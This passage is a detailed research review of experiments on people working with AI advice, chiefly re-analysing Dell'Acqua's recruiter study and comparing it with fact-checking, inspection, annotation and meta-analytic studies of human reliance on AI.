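| Less experience of AI advice | 71.9% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 86.2% |
| More experience of AI advice | 72.9% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 80.8% |

Only the more experienced recruiters did better with the weaker AI. Less experienced recruiters did better the more accurate their AI was. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced recruiters tend to think for themselves, which helps when the AI makes many mistakes and hurts when it makes none. The results for the near-perfect AI fit this explanation well. That AI raised joint accuracy by 14.3 points among people with little experience of AI advice but by only 7.9 points among those with more.

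Experienced recruiters gained less from the better AI than inexperienced ones did, but they were still slightly more accurate with it (74.2% against 72.4%). Dell'Acqua writes that the experienced recruiters performed worse with the better AI, which is true only of how much they gained.

Extra effort alone may not improve accuracy. The weaker AI slowed less experienced recruiters by 9.2 seconds, almost as much as the 10.9 seconds for experienced ones. But the experienced group gained about 3 points of accuracy, while the less experienced group gained almost nothing. Perhaps a second look at a CV only helps someone who knows what to look for. However, the analysis includes only 49 less experienced recruiters, or about a dozen for each AI condition, so their estimated gains could easily be wrong by several points.

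### What Dell'Acqua concludes

Dell'Acqua's main conclusion is that the most accurate AI does not necessarily lead to the best decisions when a person is involved, so an organisation may do better with a less accurate one. How much better depends on the users' effort, learning and skills.

Dell'Acqua compares this to other cases in which people decide better with less information. Orchestras made less biased choices when they auditioned musicians behind a screen, and employers may judge CVs better with the names removed. In those cases, though, the hidden information was a distraction, whereas an AI's extra accuracy is useful to anyone who takes it into account. Dell'Acqua also suggests that human reactions to AI could help explain why companies' productivity has risen less than expected given the technology's progress.

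The conclusion is fairly optimistic for experienced workers. If people continue to work with imperfect AI, experts' insistence on their own judgment is valuable, and they may gain more from AI than novices do. That habit would be a hindrance if machines simply replaced people.

Recruiters with the better AI were right slightly more often than those with no AI, and spent about as long on each application. Later descriptions have sometimes overstated the result. In an interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua described falling asleep at the wheel as a fall in performance that happens when people copy an AI's answers without checking them. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

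Dell'Acqua recommends "custom AI" that keeps people engaged where their attention can improve the outcome, rather than simply buying worse AI. The paper also mentions stronger incentives and more interesting tasks as possible remedies, but gives no detailed design. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article about the study from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, is more specific. An AI could show how confident it is, flag borderline cases as uncertain, or ask for the person's own view before it reveals a recommendation. The recruiter experiment tested none of these, because its AI groups differed only in how accurate the AI was and how the instructions described it.

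## How much weight the recruiter result can bear

The recruiter experiment's evidence about accuracy is much weaker than its evidence about time. Collins has a hunch that the difference in accuracy would disappear if someone repeated the experiment, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would remain.

### Could chance explain the accuracy result?

When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, recruiters with the weaker AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the better AI (p = 0.52). These numbers imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the better AI to about 4 points in favour of the weaker one, so the experiment can't show which AI led to more accurate decisions.

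The experiment had little chance of finding a clear reversal. Its results are so noisy that the true gap would have to be more than 4 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. In the worked example of Dell'Acqua's model, replacing the 75% AI with the 85% one lowered performance by only 0.6 points. The experiment could easily have missed a reversal of that size, so its failure to find a clear one is not evidence against the model.

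The same interval supports quite well the more modest claim that most of the better AI's extra accuracy didn't carry over into the final decisions. The better AI made the right recommendation 10 points more often than the weaker one, but it probably didn't raise joint accuracy by more than about 2 points. An employer considering paying more for the better AI would want to know that, whether or not there is a reversal.

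The case for an actual reversal depends on the confidence-weighted score, where the p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments. Dell'Acqua calls both results significant, although 0.06 is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The experiment also had two main measures, which gave it two chances to find an effect and is a reason to require a lower p-value from each. But the theory predicted the direction of the difference, and testing for that direction alone would halve the p-values to about 0.03. These two corrections roughly cancel out, so the result remains borderline.

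Preregistration would be a good defence against the suspicion that a researcher picked the more favourable measure after seeing the results. Dell'Acqua reports registering the hypotheses, main analyses and variables before contacting any recruiter, and describes both accuracy measures as preregistered. But the paper lists the registration as embargoed, and Collins still couldn't check it in December 2024. Collins understood the registration to emphasise the confidence-weighted score, while the paper treats the two measures equally. The main result is borderline if the registration does put that score first, but if it puts right-or-wrong decisions first, the experiment found no difference on its main measure.

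The confidence-weighted score can also reward overconfidence. Anyone who is right more often than not will score best on average by claiming to be extremely confident every time. A group could therefore raise its average by feeling surer about everything, without making better decisions or knowing which ones were doubtful.

Higher average confidence among recruiters with the weaker AI could account for the part of the gap that extra right decisions don't explain. Given each group's joint accuracy, the published scores would result if recruiters with the weaker AI averaged 4.2 out of 5 in confidence, those with the better AI averaged 3.9, and neither group was surer of its right decisions than of its wrong ones. Dell'Acqua doesn't report average confidence, so this explanation remains open. It is plausible, because people who spend 30 seconds on an application may feel surer than people who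 spend 19.

### Was it the AI or the description?

The two groups had different AIs and also read different descriptions of them. Besides the percentages and the phrases about performance and mistakes, the instructions said that the consultancy had been "very pleased" with the candidates selected by the better AI and "pleased" with those selected by the weaker one. The instructions also described the better AI as right in the "vast majority" of cases and the weaker one as right in the "large majority".

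Collins points out that nobody can tell which of these differences changed the recruiters' behaviour. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, because people tend to react similarly to numbers in that range, but that some of the wording might have had one. If so, an employer could buy the 85% AI, describe it less favourably and keep its recruiters attentive.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), tested whether a stated accuracy figure can have an effect by itself. The researchers asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read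 nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

The workers followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60% or 70% or wasn't given. A percentage alone can change behaviour, which is evidence against Collins's hunch. But nearly all the clear differences were between the two high figures and the rest, and the researchers tested nothing between 70% and 90%, so their results don't show whether people would distinguish 75% from 85%.

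Experience also weakened the effect. After 20 predictions, Yin and colleagues told the workers that the model had been right 80% of the time. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. The effect of a stated accuracy of 70% no longer differed significantly from that of 90% or 95%. The recruiters had only eight practice decisions to learn from, so they probably remained more influenced by the descriptions. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also found that people's willingness to follow a model depends on both the accuracy they read about and the accuracy they observe.

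People don't always take such numbers at face value. In the deception-detection experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), trust generally fell with the stated accuracy. But people trusted a machine more when told it was right 50% of the time than when told nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect.

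The best defence of Dell'Acqua's interpretation is that all the phrases described how good the recruiters' AI was, and the theory is about what people do when they believe an AI is good. If "very pleased" made recruiters relax, that still supports the theory, and firms that buy software also hear such descriptions from vendors. This reasonably defends the claim that faith in an AI reduces effort. It gives less support to the claim that a more accurate AI is a worse partner, because an employer can change the description without changing the AI. "Very pleased" may also have hinted at what the client wanted, and a freelancer who hopes to be hired again might follow an AI that the client likes.

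### Recruiters overruled the better AI too often

Recruiters with the better AI lost more than ten points of accuracy by using their own judgment instead of accepting every recommendation. Recruiters' involvement made almost no difference to accuracy with the weaker AI. Collins argues that, if anything, the recruiters relied on the AI too little, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

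The AI would also have scored higher than the recruiters on the confidence-weighted measure, which Collins wasn't sure about. Someone who copied the better AI and chose the middle confidence rating every time would have averaged 7.25, while the recruiters who had that AI averaged 7.16.

The joint-accuracy formula gives a rough idea of where the ten points went. Joint accuracy and the share of recommendations that recruiters followed are together enough to work out the error-catching rate and the wrongful override rate. (This is a new calculation from the published averages, not a result that the paper reports.)

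| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-alone accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Joint accuracy | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| How often recruiters followed the AI | 53% | 74% |
| Implied error-catching rate | 95% | 52% |
| Implied wrongful override rate | 31% | 22% |

In 100 applications, the better AI would make 15 mistakes. On these figures, recruiters corrected about 8 of them and let 7 through, but they also overruled about 18 correct recommendations. They checked too little to catch every mistake, but trusting the AI too little caused more of their errors. If they had caught all 15 mistakes but still overruled as much good advice, they would have been right only 82% of the time.

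This habit could also explain much of why recruiters did not benefit more from the better AI. Suppose they had caught 52% of mistakes and overruled 22% of correct recommendations whichever AI they had. Joint accuracy would then have been 71.7% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. A ten-point improvement in the AI would have raised joint accuracy by less than three points, even with no change in how carefully people checked.

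The figures for the weaker AI are hard to believe. Recruiters with no AI were right 72% of the time, and a similar group would be very unlikely to spot 95% of an AI's mistakes, especially as the instructions said those mistakes were on close calls. If the recruiters using the weaker AI had caught no more than 72% of its mistakes and still been right 75.4% of the time, they would have had to agree with it in at least 64% of cases, but the reported figure is 53%.

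Perhaps "following" meant something narrower than reaching the same yes-or-no decision. The questionnaire recruiters filled in afterwards mentions an "AI-recommended score", so a recruiter may have had to come close to a score to count as following it. Or perhaps the averages, which Dell'Acqua adjusted for recruiters' characteristics and the applications they saw, can't be combined in this way. Either problem could also distort the figures for the better AI, so the comparison between 95% and 52% is not good evidence that the better AI made people less vigilant.

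The conclusion that recruiters overruled the AI too often is safer, because it doesn't depend on how anyone measured whether they followed it. The AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74.4% of the time. They must therefore have overruled at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gives one possible reason why people reject advice they know is usually right. Participants knew that the AI was 85% accurate. When the experiment made them more concerned about their image, they followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often and substituted answers of their own that were right only about a quarter of the time. Professional recruiters on an hourly rate might likewise feel that they should add something to what the software tells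 them, although the recruiter experiment didn't test this.

Dell'Acqua has a good answer to the suggestion that employers should remove the recruiters. Most firms are reluctant to leave hiring entirely to a machine, and some applicants use websites to tailor their CVs to get past screening software, which a person might notice. If recruiters stay involved, the employer has to choose which AI to give them, and the AI's accuracy on its own isn't enough to decide that.

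The choice of remedy depends on which error is more common. If people mostly accepted wrong answers through inattention, a less accurate AI that kept them alert might be worth considering. But when they reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones, persuading them to accept more of the better AI's advice would do more good.

### Did following the advice do harm?

Dell'Acqua argues that recruiters with the better AI performed worse because they followed it more. The evidence is an instrumental-variable estimate, which measures the effect of something people choose for themselves. Recruiters chose when to follow the AI, and those who followed it often may have differed from the rest in other ways. But recruiters were randomly assigned the better or worse AI, and having the better one made them follow its advice more. The method attributes any difference in accuracy between these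 two groups to this extra following.

That is valid only if the choice of AI affected accuracy in no other way, but it changed at least two other things. The advice was better, so a recruiter who followed it equally often with either AI would be more accurate with the 85% one. Recruiters with the better AI also spent about 11 seconds less on each application, which might have affected their decisions whether or not they followed the advice.

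The estimates also change sign depending on which groups the calculation includes. With all four groups, going from never to always following the AI is associated with a gain of 10 percentage points in joint accuracy. With just the two imperfect AIs, it is associated with a loss of 4 points, which could easily be chance. Whether following advice helps or hurts depends on how good the advice is, so there is no reason to expect the same result from both calculations.

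The difference in advice should favour the better AI, so by itself it would make following look less harmful than it is. The difference in time could make following look more harmful, because mistakes that people made by reading less would be counted as harm from following. The estimate also relies on the odd 53% figure. If recruiters actually followed the weaker AI 64% of the time, the gap in following between the groups would be half as large and the estimated harm about twice as large.

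The direct arithmetic is more informative. On the implied figures, about 70% of decisions to overrule the better AI were mistakes, so recruiters would probably have done better by following it more often.

### Claims about learning, and the popular account

Dell'Acqua's claim that recruiters learned to work better with the weaker AI has little support in the paper's tables. Their advantage over recruiters with no AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 points in the last 16. On the confidence-weighted score, it was 0.30 in both halves. In the results section, Dell'Acqua describes the differences between the halves as minimal.

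Recruiters might have learned something during the eight practice applications, when they still found out whether they were right, but Dell'Acqua reports no results for that phase. Once the feedback stopped, they had little to learn from. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on people working with AI should pay more attention to learning, including the role of feedback.

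The learning claim has spread anyway. The article from the HBS AI Institute repeats it and calls the experiment's results "clear and striking". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, cites the experiment as evidence for falling asleep at the wheel and repeats that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI. That comparison holds for the near-perfect AI but not for the 85% one.

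The best-known account, Mollick's (2024) *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from *Co-Intelligence*, is even less accurate. Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong. The estimated benefit of the 85% AI is too small to be statistically significant, but it is positive on both accuracy measures and in every subgroup the paper reports.

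The joint accuracy of recruiters with the better AI rose from about 73% in the first half of the scored phase to about 76% in the second, although Mollick also writes that they did not improve over time. They rejected about a quarter of the AI's recommendations, so they did not follow it blindly. The experiment did not test the extract's further claim that they became less skilled in their own judgment, because it never took the AI away again to see how well they would do without it.

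Mollick is right that recruiters with the stronger AI spent less time than those with the weaker AI. But readers will probably assume that they also did much less work than those with no AI, and they didn't.

### No sign of a replication

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, varied the accuracy of an AI adviser in a task where people tried to work out which game-show contestant was telling the truth. Advice that was right 60% of the time improved their answers, while advice that was right 20% or 40% of the time did not, so there was no reversal. But participants guessed before they saw the AI's guess, so the advice had little opportunity to reduce their effort. Each AI also came with a different set of transcripts.

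Without a replication of the recruiter result, the general replication record of the social sciences is a rough guide to its reliability. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For about 49% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

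The recruiter study is a later working paper, so these figures apply only loosely. Its accuracy result is probably less likely to replicate than most, because the p-value is borderline. Even if the true difference in the confidence-weighted score were equal to the estimate, a second experiment of the same size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. The difference in time is much more likely to replicate, because its p-value is below 0.005.

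Collins would like to see a replication that mixes the wordings. The simplest version would pair each AI with each description, leaving out the percentages or keeping them true, so that researchers could separate the effect of better advice from that of a more favorable description. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap in joint accuracy, an experiment like this one would also need roughly 1,500 recruiters using the two imperfect AIs, compared with 81 in Dell'Acqua's analysis.

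## Other experiments that varied the AI's accuracy or confidence

In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested for a reversal indirectly. They measured how accurate people were at each level of GPT-4o's confidence, and used this to predict how accurate people would be with a better AI. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but the results imply that a better AI would still lead to more accurate decisions.

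### The fact-checking experiment

The participants were US adults on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, then gave their own. An answer above 50% counted as classifying the statement as true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning a $20 prize. After each statement, they learned whether it was true.

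The researchers had adjusted GPT-4o's estimates so that they were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right about 70% of the time on those statements, and about 80% of the time on statements it rated 20% likely, by judging them false.

The analysis centres on V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI gives it a probability x of being true. In the first stage, 1,501 people made 45,030 decisions. V was about 62% when x was 50% and 64% when x was 57%. It was higher towards both ends of the scale, at 73% when x was 24% and 79% when x was 81%.

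To see why the shape of this curve matters, suppose an AI rates 100 statements as 57% likely to be true. People would classify about 64 of them correctly. A better AI might sort the same statements into 42 that it rates 24% likely and 58 that it rates 81% likely, which still averages 57%. People would now get about 76 right. (This is a new calculation from the published values of V.)

Every split of this kind helps, or at least does no harm, if V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below it. Convexity also makes full disclosure the best policy whenever people make the decision, because a coarser estimate, such as 57% for the whole batch, discards the information gained by sorting. The estimated curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96).

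A more accurate AI can make decisions worse only if V, the chance of a correct decision, follows a different curve from the fact-checkers', which had no sudden drop. In the worked example of Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter checks whenever the AI leaves the probability between 10% and 90%. Checking always reveals the truth, so V is 100% throughout that range. Just past 90% she stops checking and V drops to 90%, then climbs back to 100% as the probability rises. An AI that moves many cases just past 90% therefore makes her decisions worse.

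Results may differ in other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Ruru Hoong in which people made better decisions when they saw a plain yes-or-no recommendation than when they saw the AI's full estimate. People there knew nothing that the AI didn't, so letting the AI decide would have been better still.

### Did the curve predict what people would do?

Predictions from V assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested this assumption in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. They used the first-stage curve to predict accuracy under several ways of dividing the work, and registered the plan for the test in August 2024. The following month, 2,000 new people each judged eight statements under every arrangement, in random order.

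| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no AI estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| People, with a rough estimate (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| People, with the AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with no individual estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
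| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

(The times are averages over all statements, and count zero for those the AI decides.)

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people with no AI estimate, who did better than expected, so showing people the exact estimates raised accuracy by 3.5 points rather than the predicted 6.2. This is probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, which the method doesn't account for. The curve therefore predicts well which arrangement is best, but is less precise about how much people gain from extra information.

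The rough and exact estimates led to almost the same accuracy. This comparison resembles a test of a weaker AI against a stronger one, but the two sets of estimates were very close in quality, because rounding changed the AI's implied answer only for statements it rated between 40% and 50% likely to be true.

### Why working less did little harm

Seeing the AI's estimate cut the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, or about 8%. The reduction was larger when the AI was confident, at 7.0 seconds for statements it rated above 75% and 4.4 seconds for those it rated below 25%, compared with 1.0 second for those in between.

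These savings are a better guide to crowd-out than the 40% fall in time between the AI's least and most confident advice in the first stage. Part of that fall came from the statements being easier, whereas the second stage compares similar statements with and without the estimate. Seeing the estimate widened the gap in time between statements rated above 75% and those in the middle by about 6 seconds, or an eighth of the average time. This doesn't conflict with the 40% figure, which compares only the two extremes, but it suggests that much of the original fall wasn't crowd-out.

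Even the 8% cut in time is uncertain. It comes from comparing the same people under different arrangements, and they may have slowed down without an estimate because they had got used to having one. A comparison using only each person's first arrangement shows no cut in time, but it is too imprecise to rule out a saving of 4 seconds.

Agarwal and colleagues say that AI reduced human effort less in their experiment than in the recruiter experiment, where the reduction was nearly 40%, but that figure compares recruiters who had the better AI with those who had the weaker one. Compared with no AI, the better AI saved recruiters only about 7% of their time, which is similar to the saving in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

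To estimate the effect of the reduced effort, the researchers measured how accurate people's own information was at each level of effort when they had seen no AI estimate. They then calculated how accurate it would be at the lower levels of effort people chose when they could see the estimates. It fell by only 0.1 points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated below 25%. This analysis wasn't preregistered, and it captures only losses that show up as less time, fewer clicks or less reported use of outside sources. It would miss any loss from people thinking less hard in the same amount of time. V would include that loss because it measures final accuracy, whatever the cause.

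Crowd-out was too weak to produce a reversal partly because people cut back mainly where the AI was most often right. They also never cut back very far: even with the AI's exact estimate, they reported using outside sources for 63% of statements. And they had little accuracy to lose, since without AI they were right 68.9% of the time, only 3.5 points more than if they had called every statement true. A reversal is more likely when people are very accurate if they try, as in Dell'Acqua's model.

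### Too much faith in their own research

Responding too little to the AI's estimate was a bigger problem than inattention. Whenever the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied it.

People could under-respond to the AI because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. Most of the evidence here points to overconfidence. Statements that participants reported as certainly false were true 29% of the time, and those they reported as certainly true were false 16% of the time.

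Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave to each source of evidence, on a scale where 1 is the right weight if the two sources are independent. People gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and their own information a weight of 1.6. Suppose that half of all statements are true, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a person's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. Giving both sources a weight of 1 makes the odds 4 to 3 in favour of "true", a probability of 57%. With the estimated weights, the person puts the probability at about 34% and overrules the AI.

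The researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Persuading these participants to trust the AI more would therefore have done little. They needed to learn how often their own searches misled them, and seeing the right answer after every statement had evidently not taught them this. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues pointed to distrust of the AI instead.

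### Giving people only the uncertain cases

The best arrangement let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and left the other cases to people, who saw the estimate. Its decisions were correct 74.9% of the time. That is 1.6 percentage points better than the AI alone and 2.6 points better than having people decide everything with the AI's help, which took more than twice as much human time.

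This selective automation works because it gives people the uncertain cases, where they do better than the AI. It also keeps people from seeing most of the cases in which they would put in less effort or wrongly overrule the AI.

Hiding the AI's estimate from the people who handled the uncertain cases made almost no difference (accuracy was 74.7%). Nearly all of the benefit came from choosing whether a person or the AI should decide each statement, and very little came from the two working on the same statement. A better way of combining their answers would not have helped much either, since a statistical model that had both the AI's estimate and the person's answer for every statement reached 75.3%.

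Under selective automation, nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Just above the 69% cut-off, the AI is wrong about three times in ten. That is acceptable if the aim is to get the most statements right, as it was here, but less so if a few of the mistakes would do serious harm. Selective automation also depends on the AI's estimates staying calibrated. Where the law or public opinion requires a person to make every decision, the best option tested was to show people the AI's estimate.

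### What would happen with a much better AI?

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what V implies for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which they ran on 5,000 of the statements with access to web search.

| | AI alone | People decide, with the AI's estimate | Best split | Share of statements left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
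| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

If people make every decision, joint accuracy is about 9 points higher with Sol, the better AI, than with GPT-4o, so there is no reversal. But people add 0.8 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and subtract 3.4 points from Sol's. People overrule the AI too often when it is confident, and Sol is confident about most statements. Under the best split between people and Sol, people still handle about one statement in seven, but they improve accuracy by only 0.4 points (before rounding) because they barely beat the AI on most of those statements.

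These figures are predictions from V, and the researchers did not test them on new participants. They are based on the assumption that people who see "90%" from Sol would be as accurate as people who saw "90%" from GPT-4o, which may be too optimistic. Participants could improve on GPT-4o's estimates by searching the web. Sol has already searched, so a quick search probably doesn't settle the statements for which its estimates are still uncertain.

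Sol's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### Early mistakes, and the work of correcting them

V describes how people react to the AI's confidence in a single case. People might also form a general view of an AI from its record, and check less after it has made a good start. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure attributed to an AI but written by the researchers, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect.

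Workers were randomly assigned to see first three suggestions that were either all right or all wrong. The other seven suggestions were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong. Because only the AI's early record differed, any difference in the workers' accuracy on those seven would have come from what they had concluded about the AI.

Workers who had seen three wrong suggestions caught about as many of the later mistakes as workers who had seen three right ones. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly stop checking after a good start, but three suggestions are a short record, and workers who missed the early mistakes had no reason to become more careful. The AI was also poor throughout the scored part. Accepting all seven suggestions would have been right only 43% of the time, while the workers were right about two-thirds of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't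 show how people behave with an AI that rarely fails.

The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Workers who had to enter the figure accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). The abstract presents the requirement as harmful because of the wrong suggestions they accepted. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. In terms of the joint-accuracy formula, the requirement lowered both the error-catching rate and the wrongful override rate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The requirement would be more likely to help with a more accurate AI, because workers would have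 more right suggestions to wrongly reject and fewer wrong ones to catch.

Workers could not catch many of the mistakes however hard they tried. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. That may help explain why a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptical workers did, but these attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the workers could be responsible.

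### Restaurant inspectors who preferred their own lists

AI can crowd out human effort only if people are willing to rely on it. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, studied restaurant inspectors in a large US city who were mostly unwilling to do so. An earlier draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), under the same title, describes the trial in detail.

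For eight weeks in 2016, the city gave each inspector a list that mixed restaurants from three sources in random order. Some were the inspector's own priorities. Others came from a simple algorithm, which ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The rest came from a machine-learning model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but didn't say that an algorithm had chosen them.

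Both algorithms were much better than the inspectors at finding problems. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points on a scale that weights violations by severity. Those that either algorithm had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked in the top 20.

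When inspectors didn't follow the algorithms' lists, their most common explanation was that the lists ignored travel distance. But they often passed over a listed restaurant that was closer than the one they visited next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign that inspectors prioritized overdue inspections or more serious violations. The inspectors may have been following rules of thumb about which kinds of restaurant tend to be dirty.

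The sophisticated algorithm did no better than the simple one, and inspectors ignored both about equally often, so the trial can't show how people respond to a more accurate AI. With only 361 completed inspections, it also can't rule out a difference of nearly 4 points in either direction between the two algorithms. And because inspectors chose where to go, we don't know what they would have found at the restaurants they skipped. The trial is still good evidence that experienced staff can under-respond to an algorithm in their normal jobs. When that happens, an organisation gains little from buying a better algorithm until its staff start using the current one.

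### Two AIs that make different kinds of mistake

Overall accuracy also doesn't measure which kinds of mistakes the AI makes, and some take far more work to fix than others. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who marked faces in videos so that software could blur them. One group worked without AI. A second used a "restrained" AI, which marked a face only when its confidence was fairly high and so missed more faces. The third used a "zealous" AI, which missed fewer faces but marked more things that weren't faces.

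The researchers designed the two AIs to score similarly on a standard measure that combines both kinds of error, but annotators with the zealous AI finished sooner and found more of the faces. The zealous AI's errors were easier to correct, because deleting a false mark takes two clicks, however long it stays on screen, while adding a missing face can mean drawing and adjusting a box over many frames.

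In a second part, all the annotators worked without AI. Those who had used the restrained AI showed signs of performing worse as a result. An employer choosing between two AIs of similar accuracy should therefore consider what work each leaves for people to do.

### When do people and AI beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, so the paper put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of the results.

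People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about performance would therefore, on average, have done better to use the better of the two alone than to combine them.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that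 people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

This divide isn't a reversal. When an AI becomes more accurate than people, the combination starts to do worse than the AI alone, but it can still keep getting more accurate, as in the projection for Sol. People also gained more from AI in the experiments where the AI was better than they were. This is some evidence against reversals being common, although the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

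The type of task mattered too. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when it was to create something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no clear difference.

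Some of the disappointing results may come from how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned whether their answers had been right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, especially when people also saw explanations of the AI's advice. The evidence is tentative because none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers got feedback after every statement but still relied too little on the AI.

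In over 95% of the combinations in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. On average, their combinations did better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The fact-checking experiment is much stronger evidence for dividing the work, at least when the AI can identify the cases it is unsure about.

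## Laboratory tests of why people stop checking

People may check a better AI less often because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, or because they mean to check but fail to. The remedy depends on the reason. An employer can give people who are saving effort a stronger reason to check, but that may do little for people whose attention has drifted without their noticing.

The table sets out four explanations of how people respond to an AI's advice.

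| Explanation | What the person does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible saving of effort | Skips checks that cost her more than they are worth | She checks less when failures are rarer, checking is harder or mistakes cost less |
| Lapses of attention | Means to check, but her attention goes elsewhere | She misses more as time passes or other tasks compete, even when a lot is at stake |
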